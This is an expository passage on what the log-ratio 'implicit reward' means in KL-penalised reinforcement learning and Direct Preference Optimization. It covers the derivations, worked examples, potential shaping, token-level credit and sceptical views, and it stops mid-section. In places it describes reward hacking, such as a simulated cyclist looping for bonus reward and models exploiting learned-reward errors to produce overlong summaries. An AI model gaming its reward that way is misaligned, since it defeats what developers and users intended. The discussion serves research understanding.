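# What a reward learned relative to a reference policy means

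## Reward, reference policy and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act from a numerical score, the reward. The agent acts according to a policy, a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model is such a policy. For every prompt, it specifies a distribution over responses, and it generates a response by sampling from that distribution (*Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards*, 2026). Below, x stands for a prompt, y for a response, and π(y|x) for the probability that the policy π gives to y after x.

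Developers train a language model first on large amounts of text, which it learns to predict, then usually on examples of good answers, and finally on a reward. The reward training should improve the answers without undoing what the earlier training achieved, so developers subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy, written π_ref. The reference is often the base model, meaning the language model from which the reward training starts.

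If training with a KL penalty reaches its optimum, anyone who has both the trained policy and the reference policy can recover the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Apart from that term, the reward of a response equals a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. This scaled logarithm is the log-ratio reward, which many papers call the implicit reward, though researchers disagree about what it is.

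### The penalised objective

The usual measure of distance between the two policies is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

The KL divergence KL(π‖π_ref) is the average natural log of the ratio π/π_ref over responses sampled from π. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies assign the same probabilities. It is also asymmetric, because a response with zero probability under π adds nothing to the sum, while a response that has positive probability under π but zero under π_ref makes the sum infinite.

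Training then looks for the policy that maximises, on average over prompts,

E_{y∼π}[ r(x,y) ] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(x,y) is the reward and β is the weight on the penalty. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. Conventions differ on this point: *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026), for instance, reports the reciprocal, so that a larger number there means stronger pressure from the preferences.

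In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early use of this objective with a reward learned from human judgments, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and to summarise articles. Human labellers picked the best of four samples, a second network learned to predict their picks, and the language model then trained on that network's score minus β log(π/π_ref). One reason for the penalty was that the learned score is only reliable for text similar to what it was fitted on. Another was that the penalty encourages variety, since it partly rewards the model for spreading probability across more outputs.

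Ziegler and colleagues' remaining reason for the penalty was to keep the text coherent and on topic in the style tasks, where the labellers judged only style. The learned reward therefore described only part of what the trained model was supposed to do, and the reference policy supplied another part.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or divides it among ties, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They prefer to treat the penalised problem as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior, the reward as evidence, and the optimal policy as the posterior.

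### The optimum and its inversion

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra. Fix a prompt. Both terms of the objective are averages under π, so they combine into the average of r − β log(π/π_ref). Dividing by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x,y)/β

The term r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), so it can move into the denominator, which becomes π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). These products are positive, but they do not in general sum to one over all responses. Call their sum Z(x), the partition function:

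Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)

Dividing each product by Z(x) gives a proper probability distribution,

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

and the quantity to minimise is now KL(π‖π*) − log Z(x). Since Z(x) does not depend on π, only the divergence matters, and it reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*. So π* is the one optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the derivation in this form and trace the result to earlier work, including a 2007 paper by Peters and Schaal on robot control; Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of a textbook on training with human feedback, writes out every intermediate step. The same algebra prices a mistake. As *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows, any other policy falls short of the optimum by exactly β KL(π‖π*).

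*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the result as a tilt of the reference toward high-reward responses. The tilt multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that depends on its reward, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A response with zero probability under the reference therefore stays at zero for any finite reward.

Taking logarithms of the formula for π* and solving for r gives the inverted formula:

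r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The first term on the right is the log-ratio reward. The second depends on the prompt but not the response. Nobody can compute it exactly for a realistic language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. In Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, the model wrote 24 tokens (word fragments) from a vocabulary of 50,257, so each passage had more than 10^112 possible continuations.

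A small example, with β = 1, will serve from here on. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses.

| Response | Reference probability | Trained probability | Ratio | Log-ratio reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 4 | 1.39 |

After training, A and B are equally likely, but B has the higher reward, by 0.69. The reference policy made A twice as likely as B, and the difference in reward offsets that. Someone who looked only at the trained policy would see no preference between A and B.

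The trained policy is optimal for these rewards. Its average reward is 0.35 and its penalty is 0.35, for a net score of 0. Staying at the reference incurs no penalty but gives an average reward of −0.28. Putting all the probability on C gives a reward of 1.39 and a penalty of 2.30, for a net score of −0.92. With the same rewards, lowering β to 0.5 would raise the optimal probability of C from 0.4 to 0.78.

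Here Z(x) happens to equal 1, so the log-ratios equal the rewards, but the two can differ. Rewards of 9.31, 10 and 11.39 produce the same trained policy, because adding 10 to every reward multiplies Z(x) by e^10 and that factor cancels. The log-ratios stay at −0.69, 0 and 1.39, while β log Z(x) increases by 10.

### Comparisons and Direct Preference Optimization

So far the reward has simply been there. In practice it usually comes from comparisons, since people are poor at giving consistent absolute scores, as Ziegler and colleagues noticed in their early experiments. To get from comparisons to numbers one needs a model of how people choose. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

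P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) ), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u))

The logistic curve σ turns a difference of 0 into a 50% chance, a difference of 1 into 73%, and a difference of 2 into 88%. With the rewards in the example, people would prefer B to A two times in three and C to A eight times in nine. The assumption is strong because it rules out, for example, people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

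The older procedure fits an explicit reward model, a separate network that scores each response, to the comparisons and then runs reinforcement learning with that score as the reward. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) stress in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* that the explicit model differs little from the log-ratio. Both can use the same data, loss and starting language model, but the explicit model computes its score with an extra linear layer on the network's internal representation, while the log-ratio is computed from the probabilities the network gives to the words.

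Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the separate network. Their step is to put the inverted formula into the Bradley-Terry model. Both responses answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and drops out of the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that a computer can evaluate:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( β log( π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x) ) − β log( π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x) ) )

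Training replaces the unknown π* with the network being trained and adjusts its weights to make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. It uses no sampling or reinforcement learning. The network begins as a copy of the reference, so all log-ratios start at zero and the formula gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The more the current log-ratios favor the rejected response, the larger the update, so a pair that the network already ranks correctly by a wide margin has little further effect.

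The loss depends only on the margin between the two responses' log-ratios. Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, with the rejected one falling further, so a preferred response can end training with a negative log-ratio. This makes the sign of the log-ratio hard to read as approval or disapproval. It is consistent with the derivation, which never fixes the level of the reward. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same comparisons and lead to the same optimal policy.

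In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with an explicit reward model, or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, against 57% for reinforcement learning. DPO spread quickly, and developers still use it. For example, it is the first stage of alignment training for the open model family described in *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

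### Potential shaping

The freedom to add a function of the prompt is a special case of a much older result in reinforcement learning. In tasks with many steps, designers often add extra rewards to guide a slow learner. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate how this goes wrong with a bicycle that receives a reward of -1 for each move and 100 for reaching a goal on the right. If each move to the right also earns a bonus of 3, a rider can gain 1 on every round trip by going right and back forever, and no longer has a reason to reach the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when their simulated rider circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

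Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified the additions that are safe. Choose any function Φ of the state, a potential, and add to each step's reward the change in Φ over that step. This is potential shaping. Take an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_T, and add up the extra rewards:

[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_{T−1})] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

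Every intermediate potential appears in the sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel. If all episodes from s₀ end at the same potential, by convention zero, shaping changes the total reward of every course of action by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and cannot change which is best. The bicycle still earns 3 for moving right, but it now loses 3 for moving back, so a round trip again has a total reward of −2. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step, the added term becomes γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), where s′ is the next state, and the intermediate potentials still cancel. The KL penalty does not involve the reward, so the argument also applies to the penalised objective.

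Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward may change the optimal policy unless one assumes more about the environment. They allow multiplying all rewards by a positive number as well, since this leaves the optimal policy unchanged in ordinary reinforcement learning, but under a KL penalty it can change the policy because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.

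A language model produces its response one token at a time, and this is where shaping meets the log-ratio. Treat the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state s, and the next token as the action a. In a paper of 2024 on the step-by-step version of DPO, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, show that at the optimum

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of a state, the best total of reward minus penalty still obtainable from there. The log-ratio of a single token is thus the token's reward plus a shaping term, with V as the potential. It measures the token's advantage, how much better it is than the value of the state in which the model chose it.

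Summed over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the total reward minus V at the prompt. V at the prompt is β log Z(x), so the sum gives back the inverted formula. For a single token, the log-ratio and the reward can differ a great deal. In the usual set-up, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, the reward model's score arrives only at the end of the completion. A token in the middle then has no reward of its own, so its log-ratio comes entirely from the change in V.

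### Two routes to a reward

The inverted formula is a statement about optimal policies, and researchers put it to two quite different uses.

One use of the log-ratio between a policy and its reference is to fit a reward to comparisons, as DPO does. The developer picks the reference, and people or other models supply the judgments. The log-ratio is a convenient way to write a score that has to agree with those judgments, so a bad fit will be visible in the data.

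The other is to infer a reward from behaviour. The researcher has no comparisons, only a policy or a record of what a person or an animal did, and solves for a reward that would make this behaviour optimal. This is called inverse reinforcement learning. Such a reward can always be found as long as the reference gives nonzero probability to everything the behaviour includes. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* uses this fact to make a chosen distribution the optimum. It sets the reward to a log-density correction, which is positive where the reference gives a response too little probability and negative where it gives too much. Rafailov and colleagues likewise conclude in the 2024 paper that any language model is optimal for some token-by-token reward. Finding such a reward is therefore no evidence that anything in the agent's history or make-up corresponds to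 it.

In some cases, the assumption is known to be false. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 dropped the KL penalty from training, while those of Kimi K2 kept it. One can compute log-ratios for all three models against their starting checkpoints, but the derivation above can't be used to interpret the log-ratios of the two models trained without the penalty.

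The reference is, in theory, only a choice of coordinates when the reward is fitted to comparisons, but when the reward is inferred from behaviour, the reference is an assumption, and changing it changes the inferred reward. In the example, B scores 0.69 more than A although the trained policy treats them alike. That 0.69 might be a true difference in reward, a measure of how far training moved the two probabilities, or one of many values that fit the same behaviour equally well. The remaining question is when each interpretation is correct.

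## The view that the log-ratio is a true reward

Rafailov and colleagues subtitled their DPO paper *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, and they meant it literally. They argue that a network trained with DPO represents a reward as fully as a separate scoring network would, and that nothing is lost by writing that reward as a log-ratio. Their analysis begins with how much comparisons can reveal about a reward, because the argument depends on it.

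### Rewards that comparisons cannot tell apart

Definition 1 of the DPO paper calls two rewards r and r′ equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt:

r(x,y) − r′(x,y) = f(x) for some function f

All possible rewards fall into equivalence classes. In the example with responses A, B and C, the rewards −0.69, 0 and 1.39 belong to the same class as 9.31, 10 and 11.39, which are each 10 higher. Rewards of 0, 0 and 1.39 belong to a different class, because they make A and B equally good.

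Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences (Lemma 1). This is immediate for the Bradley-Terry model, which uses only reward differences, but the proof also covers rankings of several responses. In the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings, a person picks the top response with probability proportional to exp(r), then picks the next one from the remainder in the same way, and so on. Adding f(x) to every reward multiplies every term by exp(f(x)), which cancels at each pick. Equivalent rewards also have the same optimal policy under the KL penalty (Lemma 2), because dividing by Z(x) cancels the shift.

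The argument also needs the converse of Lemma 1, that rewards from different classes predict different preferences. Inverting the logistic curve proves it:

r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂) = log( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the share of choices in which people prefer y₁ to y₂. If people prefer C to A eight times in nine, the difference in reward is log 8, or 2.08. Someone who knew P for every pair of responses to a prompt would know every difference in reward within that prompt, and so would know the class. Neither π_ref nor β appears in the formula. Even the scale of the reward comes from the people, since it reflects how consistently they choose.

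### One log-ratio in every class

By Theorem 1, every equivalence class contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) if the reference gives every response a positive probability. The proof starts with any reward r and its optimal policy π_r under the KL penalty. By the inverted formula, r minus β log Z(x) equals the log-ratio reward of π_r. Since β log Z(x) depends only on the prompt, this log-ratio reward is in the same class as r. So for any preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model, some policy has a log-ratio that reproduces them exactly.

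The paper's appendix adds that each class has only one such member. Suppose the log-ratios of two policies π and π′ differ by f(x). Then π′(y|x) = π(y|x) exp(f(x)/β) for every response. Summing over responses gives 1 on the left and exp(f(x)/β) on the right, so f(x) is zero. The log-ratio is thus the member of the class for which Z(x) equals 1. The true reward is usually a different member. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) makes this explicit by guaranteeing only that the rewards a set of policies can express include the true reward plus some shift for each prompt.

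Choosing this member has a practical advantage in reinforcement learning, which becomes noisy when rewards carry a large offset. Developers usually subtract an estimated baseline to reduce the noise, but the log-ratio already has the exact offset removed. Removing the offset also fixes where zero falls. In their 2024 paper on the token-level version of DPO, Rafailov and colleagues show that the average log-ratio over responses sampled from the reference equals −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the policies differ. This explains why the probability of preferred answers falls, as Lambert notes. Developers commonly train the reference on those same answers first, so the answers resemble samples from the reference, and their average log-ratio has to fall.

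### Changing the reference

If comparisons alone determine the class, two developers with the same ideal data should learn the same class from different references. The running example confirms this if we keep the same preferences, with β = 1, but replace the old reference (0.6, 0.3 and 0.1) with one that makes all responses equally likely.

| Response | Log-ratio, old reference | Trained probability, old reference | Trained probability, uniform reference | Log-ratio, uniform reference |
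|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | 0.30 | 0.09 | −1.30 |
| B | 0 | 0.30 | 0.18 | −0.61 |
| C | 1.39 | 0.40 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The trained policies are quite different. With the uniform reference, C has almost three quarters of the probability and B is twice as likely as A. But each log-ratio has fallen by the same 0.61, so the differences between responses are unchanged and both models predict the same choices. Changing β would also alter the policy without changing these differences. The best argument for calling the log-ratio a reward is that the reference is, in this sense, a choice of coordinates. Changing it doesn't affect anything the comparisons could have shown.

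The log-ratio and the true reward can differ in level, which matters when comparing scores across prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives an example in which an operator must keep or replace an engine. It treats the engine's mileage as the prompt and the two actions as the responses, with β at 0.5. Keeping a low-mileage engine has a reward of 1.00 but a log-ratio of 0.24. For both actions, the log-ratio is 0.76 below the reward at low mileage and 0.10 above it at high mileage. The gap between keeping and replacing is therefore exact at each mileage, but a comparison between a low-mileage action and a high-mileage one would be wrong by 0.86. For the same reason, a developer cannot use log-ratios to tell which of two prompts received the better answer.

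### Rewards for single tokens

The 2024 paper extends the view to single tokens, and its formula for a token's log-ratio follows from the solution for whole responses. For a token a that takes the text from state s to state s′, write

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s′)

for the token's own reward plus the value of where it leads. Choosing a token in state s is then the same problem as choosing a response to a prompt, with Q in place of r. The optimum is again a tilt of the reference:

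π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp( (Q(s,a) − V(s)) / β )

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp( Q(s,a) / β )

V(s) does the work that β log Z(x) did for whole responses, and it is zero once the response has ended. Taking logarithms and substituting for Q gives

β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = Q(s,a) − V(s) = r(s,a) + V(s′) − V(s)

A token's log-ratio is its reward plus potential shaping, so Rafailov and colleagues widen their definition of equivalence to include token-level rewards that differ by potential shaping. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that when a response consists of a single step, equivalent rewards can again differ only by a shift that depends only on the prompt.

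The wider definition may look too generous, since it lets the reward of any single token change by any amount. It allows only what comparisons of complete responses leave open anyway. Suppose that two token-level rewards r and r′ give every complete response to a prompt the same total. Let Φ(s) be the sum of r′ − r over the tokens that lead from the prompt to s. Only one sequence of tokens produces a given text, so Φ really is a function of the state. Each new token changes Φ by exactly r′ − r for that token, which means that

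r′(s,a) = r(s,a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Φ is zero at the prompt and returns to zero at the end of every response because the totals agree, so the two rewards differ only by potential shaping. If the totals differ by a constant f(x), starting Φ at −f(x) gives the same result. People who judge complete responses react only to totals, so the rewards that fit their choices are the ones that shaping generates. The log-ratio is one of them, so restricting a model to log-ratios still excludes no preferences.

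### A two-token example

Suppose a response consists of two tokens, first a or b and then c or d. The reference policy makes all choices equally likely, β is 1, and the only reward is 2 for choosing c after a. We compute V backwards from the end. After a, V is log(½e² + ½) = 1.43. After b, no reward remains, so V is 0. At the start, V is log(½e^1.43 + ½) = 0.95.

| Token | Own reward | Log-ratio |
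|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 0.48 |
| b | 0 | −0.95 |
| c after a | 2 | 0.57 |
| d after a | 0 | −1.43 |
| c or d after b | 0 | 0 |

Token a has no reward of its own, but choosing it raises V from 0.95 to 1.43, so its log-ratio is 0.48. Token c has a reward of 2, but its log-ratio is only 0.57 because V was already 1.43 before the model chose it. The two log-ratios add up to 1.05, which is the reward of 2 minus the starting value of 0.95. Each of the other three responses totals −0.95, so the total for "a then c" is 2 higher than theirs, which matches the difference in reward.

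A different reward would assign 2 to a and 0 to c, and subtract 2 if d follows. The totals, the preferences, the optimal policy and the log-ratios all stay the same. Comparisons of complete responses therefore cannot show whether a or c deserves the credit. The log-ratio divides the credit in one particular way, according to how much each choice improved the prospects of a model that stays near the reference.

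That division depends on the reference. If the reference produced a only one time in ten, the log-ratio would be 1.16 instead of 0.48 for a and −0.28 for b, while the second tokens would keep their values. The lead of "a then c" would still be 2. Two developers using different references would agree about complete responses but disagree about how much credit to give the word a.

### Using the log-ratio as a reward

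If the log-ratio is a reward, it should help with tasks that rewards are used for, such as finding the faulty part of an answer. Rafailov and colleagues tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter model that they had trained by DPO on comparisons of Reddit summaries. In one post, a job applicant who had asked for $38,000 to $45,000 was offered $38,000. The researchers changed a correct summary to mention an offer of $250,000 for a management position, then computed the log-ratio of each token. The false salary and job title stood out, while the scores of the other words changed little, even though the training data ranked only whole summaries. The test was qualitative and covered a few chosen posts.

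They also used the trained model for search. Beam search extends several promising partial responses in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. For an optimal policy, searching for the most probable text is equivalent to maximizing the sum of reward, reference log-probability and remaining value, so a wider search should find better summaries. With five beams, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries rose by 10 to 15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 test prompts. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate dropped, a pattern familiar from models that exploit errors in a learned reward. A model trained by ordinary reinforcement learning behaved similarly but gained less. The evidence is indirect, because beam search uses only the policy's probabilities and would run the same way on a model that had not been trained on preferences.

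Researchers have since used token log-ratios in training. *Se-DPO* (2026), which weights tokens differently in the DPO loss, tracked these log-ratios over a training run. The ranking of tokens by the size of their log-ratio gradually approached the final ranking, but the top fifth earlier in the run overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. The theorem describes the optimum, so a log-ratio read from an unfinished run may credit the wrong tokens.

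### Mistaking advantage for reward

The 2024 paper credits the idea that a log-ratio is a shaped reward to *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023), which describes a way for agents to learn a task from demonstrations. A policy is first trained to copy the demonstrations. It is then improved through further practice, with the scaled log-ratio between the policy trained on the demonstrations and a uniform prior as the reward. Watson and colleagues call this reward coherent because that initial policy is optimal for it. Ideally the reward is positive for actions in the demonstrations, negative for other actions in the same situations, and zero in unfamiliar situations, where the policy should fall back on the prior. Ordinary networks do not reliably fall back on the prior, so they designed special ones. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with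 Learned Rewards* (2026) adapts the method to much larger policies.

Watson and colleagues have no comparison data, so their uniform prior is an assumption about the demonstrator. With that prior, the reward is the scaled logarithm of the policy plus a constant. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows in general that many rewards fit the same behaviour, and this reward is one of them.

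Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) warn about this kind of reward in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. Most methods assume that people compare two stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues think that people also consider what would have been possible. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1, so two paths of two steps each total −2. One path makes the best possible progress towards the goal, while the other wastes its steps and leaves the agent 4 points worse off than it could have been. Most people would prefer the first path, although the totals are equal. If people judge this way, a network that researchers fit as a reward has learned an advantage instead.

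Treating the advantage as a reward is mostly harmless if the advantage is exact. In ordinary reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the best action in each state has an advantage of zero, and an agent that treats advantages as rewards will still act optimally. It may even learn faster, because each step's score already includes the long-term consequences. Errors in the learned function can cause problems, however. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change comparisons between stretches of equal length, so the data do not determine whether the best action scores zero, slightly more or slightly less. If some loop of actions has a positive total, the agent can circle forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will hurry to end the episode even when it would do better to continue. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in small grid worlds, comparing an agent that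 maximised the sum of learned advantages with one that took the action with the highest advantage. The agents' performance differed in 75 trials, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total predicted which agent did better.

Part of this problem doesn't arise for language models. A text only grows, so it contains no loops, and comparisons usually involve complete responses to one prompt. For such comparisons, Knox and colleagues' account of preferences coincides with the standard one, because both responses start from the same value and end at zero. The log-ratio also can't include an arbitrary added constant. Because the trained policy's probabilities sum to one in every state, V is zero everywhere when the log-ratio itself is used as the reward with the same reference and β. The policy is then optimal for its own log-ratio, even if it fits what people want badly.

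The warning still applies to anyone who reads the log-ratio of a single token as that token's worth. In the two-token example, 0.48 describes what a model near a uniform reference can expect after token a. It mixes what people value with what the model is likely to write next.

### What the view requires

The formula for whole responses requires each token to lead to exactly one next state. In a conversation or a task with outside tools, the next state also depends on a user's reply or a search result. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, describe the optimal policy as implementing "an accurate internal reward model", but they restrict the claim to deterministic transitions. When transitions are random, the intermediate values no longer cancel along each path, so the sum of log-ratios differs from the reward by an amount that depends on the random outcomes.

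The theorem also needs a reference that gives every response a positive probability. Language models usually satisfy this, since they assign at least a minute probability to every token. But when the model itself generates the responses that people compare, a response with a minute probability will rarely be among them. The reference therefore often determines which comparisons are collected, even though in theory it does not affect which class they determine. Xie and colleagues study a choice between two responses where the reference hardly ever produces the better one. They prove that a version of DPO that collects fresh comparisons in each round can, with a probability that does not shrink, remain clearly worse than the optimum for ½exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 260 rounds for β = 0.02 and about 134,000 for β = 0.01.

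Enough data must include comparisons that link all the responses to a prompt, directly or through intermediate ones. Otherwise the data does not determine the difference in reward between unlinked groups. The comparisons must also show how often one response in a pair is preferred to the other, because a single judgment gives an estimate of 0 or 1 for P, which makes log(P/(1 − P)) infinite. The Anthropic dialogue dataset in the original DPO experiments has 170,000 conversations, each with one pair of responses and one label. A network trained on it has to estimate the proportions by generalising from similar cases, and the theorem does not cover how accurate those estimates are.

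People must also choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. If half the raters always prefer A and the other half always prefer B, the fitted difference in reward between A and B is zero, just as it would be if everyone were indifferent. The log-ratio then describes the raters' pooled preferences, which may not match any individual's. An explicit reward model fitted with the same loss has the same weakness, so this is no reason to deny that the log-ratio in particular is a reward.

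A further requirement, specific to the log-ratio, is that the network can represent the policy the reward calls for. The proof of Theorem 1 assumes it can, but a real network can represent only some policies. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows what can go wrong even with unlimited, error-free comparisons. Take three responses D, E and F with true rewards of 2, 3 and 1, a uniform reference, and a policy with a single adjustable number θ that gives them probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. Raising D's probability then always lowers E's. If nearly all comparisons are between D and F, DPO raises θ until the log-ratio puts D above F by the right amount. With β = 2 this happens at θ = 0.5, where the probabilities are 0.51, 0.19 and 0.31. The log-ratio now puts D above E by 2, though people prefer E, and the average true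 reward has dropped from 2 to 1.88.

Gopalan and colleagues prove that, in general, DPO finds the expressible log-ratio that best fits the preferences, weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the true reward is expressible up to a shift for each prompt, the weights make no difference. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs were collected. It also depends on the reference, because the expressible log-ratios are those between the policies the network can represent and that reference. So the claim that the reference is only a choice of coordinates, which holds for an unlimited network, may fail for a real one. To address this, Gopalan and colleagues add auxiliary variables to the loss, which let the fitted reward fall outside the set of expressible log-ratios.

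Some researchers extend the view to models never trained on comparisons. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a proof that any language model trained to predict the next token already contains a general reward model, which one can compute from its output scores. The proof assumes that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by experts. This assumption replaces the human judgments in DPO, and the reward depends on it much more than DPO's reward depends on those judgments, because there are no comparisons that could show the reward to be wrong.

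## The view that the log-ratio only records a change between two policies

A model that has only learned to predict text comes with no comparisons and no reference, so anyone who wants to derive a reward from it must choose a reference. The sceptical view of the log-ratio starts from this freedom to choose. On this view, β log(π/π_ref) measures how two probability distributions differ, and calling the difference a reward adds nothing. The argument uses results from several papers, even though some of them call the log-ratio a reward.

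### Exchanging the reference for the reward

Written out in full, the penalised objective is the average, over responses sampled from π, of

r(x,y) + β log π_ref(y|x) − β log π(y|x)

Take any other policy π′ that gives every response a positive probability, then subtract and add β log π′(y|x). The total stays the same, but it can now be grouped differently:

[ r(x,y) + β log( π_ref(y|x) / π′(y|x) ) ] − β log( π(y|x) / π′(y|x) )

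This is again a penalised objective, with the bracket as its reward and π′ as its reference. So a policy that is optimal for the reward r and the reference π_ref is also optimal for the reward r + β log(π_ref/π′) and the reference π′. We call this the exchange identity. The two objectives have the same value for every policy, including bad ones, so an exact gradient method would follow the same path on both. Observing how the agent learns would therefore be no better than observing how it acts for telling which objective it was trained on.

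In the example with responses A, B and C, the trained policy has probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and β is 1. Three choices of reference policy give three different rewards.

| Response | Log-ratio, reference 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Log-ratio, uniform reference | Log-ratio, reference 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.69 | −0.11 | 1.10 |
| B | 0 | −0.11 | 0 |
| C | 1.39 | 0.18 | −0.41 |

With the original reference, the reward ranks C highest and A lowest. The last reference reverses this ranking, and the uniform one ties A and B. The reward has to change because the policy stays fixed while the reference varies. When two developers instead fit the same comparisons from different references, their trained policies differ, but they get the same differences in reward between responses.

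Any policy π is optimal for any reward r if the reference is proportional to π exp(−r/β). For instance, with reference probabilities of 0.405, 0.055 and 0.540 for A, B and C, the same trained policy has a log-ratio that puts B ahead of both A and C by 2. The policy doesn't determine the reward's scale either, since multiplying the reward and β by the same number doesn't change which policy is optimal.

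### Rewards from any pair of models

The inverted formula applies to any two policies that give positive probability to the same responses, even if neither was trained from the other. *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models* (2023) relies on this when it treats any fine-tuned model as the solution to a KL-penalised problem with the pre-trained model as reference. It also describes the resulting reward as a "behavior delta", which is close to the sceptic's own wording.

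*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) goes further, concluding from the same formula that models trained on example answers or by DPO have implicitly learned the reward function embedded in their data. The claim has some support for DPO, which trains on comparisons between answers. But training on example answers never uses a reward, and the formula would still hold if the examples were gibberish.

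*Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) shows why every model is optimal for its own log-ratio, whatever its history. If the reward is the log-ratio of a model π, the penalised objective for any candidate policy q reduces to −β KL(q‖π), which is highest when q is π.

The log-ratio can be nonzero even between a model and itself. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) describes large training systems in which one program generates text and another updates the weights. The two programs compute different probabilities from identical weights because they use different numerical kernels and levels of precision. By the inverted formula, the log-ratio between these probabilities is a reward for which the model is optimal, even though it reflects only differences in rounding.

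A log-ratio that only records a change can still be useful for training. *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter student with the log-ratio between a 4-billion-parameter model after reinforcement learning and the same model before it. The paper calls this log-ratio a capability reward, but stresses that it is relative and does not depend on the absolute competence of either small model. The reinforcement learning used a KL loss coefficient of 0, so the derivation from a penalised optimum does not apply to this pair of models. The log-ratio still gives the student a direction in which to move, because it records how reinforcement learning changed the small model.

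### Imitation described as reward maximisation

On-policy distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher on text that the student itself writes. The student generates a response, the teacher's probabilities for each token serve as the standard, and training reduces KL(π‖π_T), where π is the student and π_T the teacher. No reward appears in this description. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, add and subtract the logarithm of a third policy and obtain

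−KL(π‖π_T) = E_{y∼π}[ log( π_T(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] − KL(π‖π_ref)

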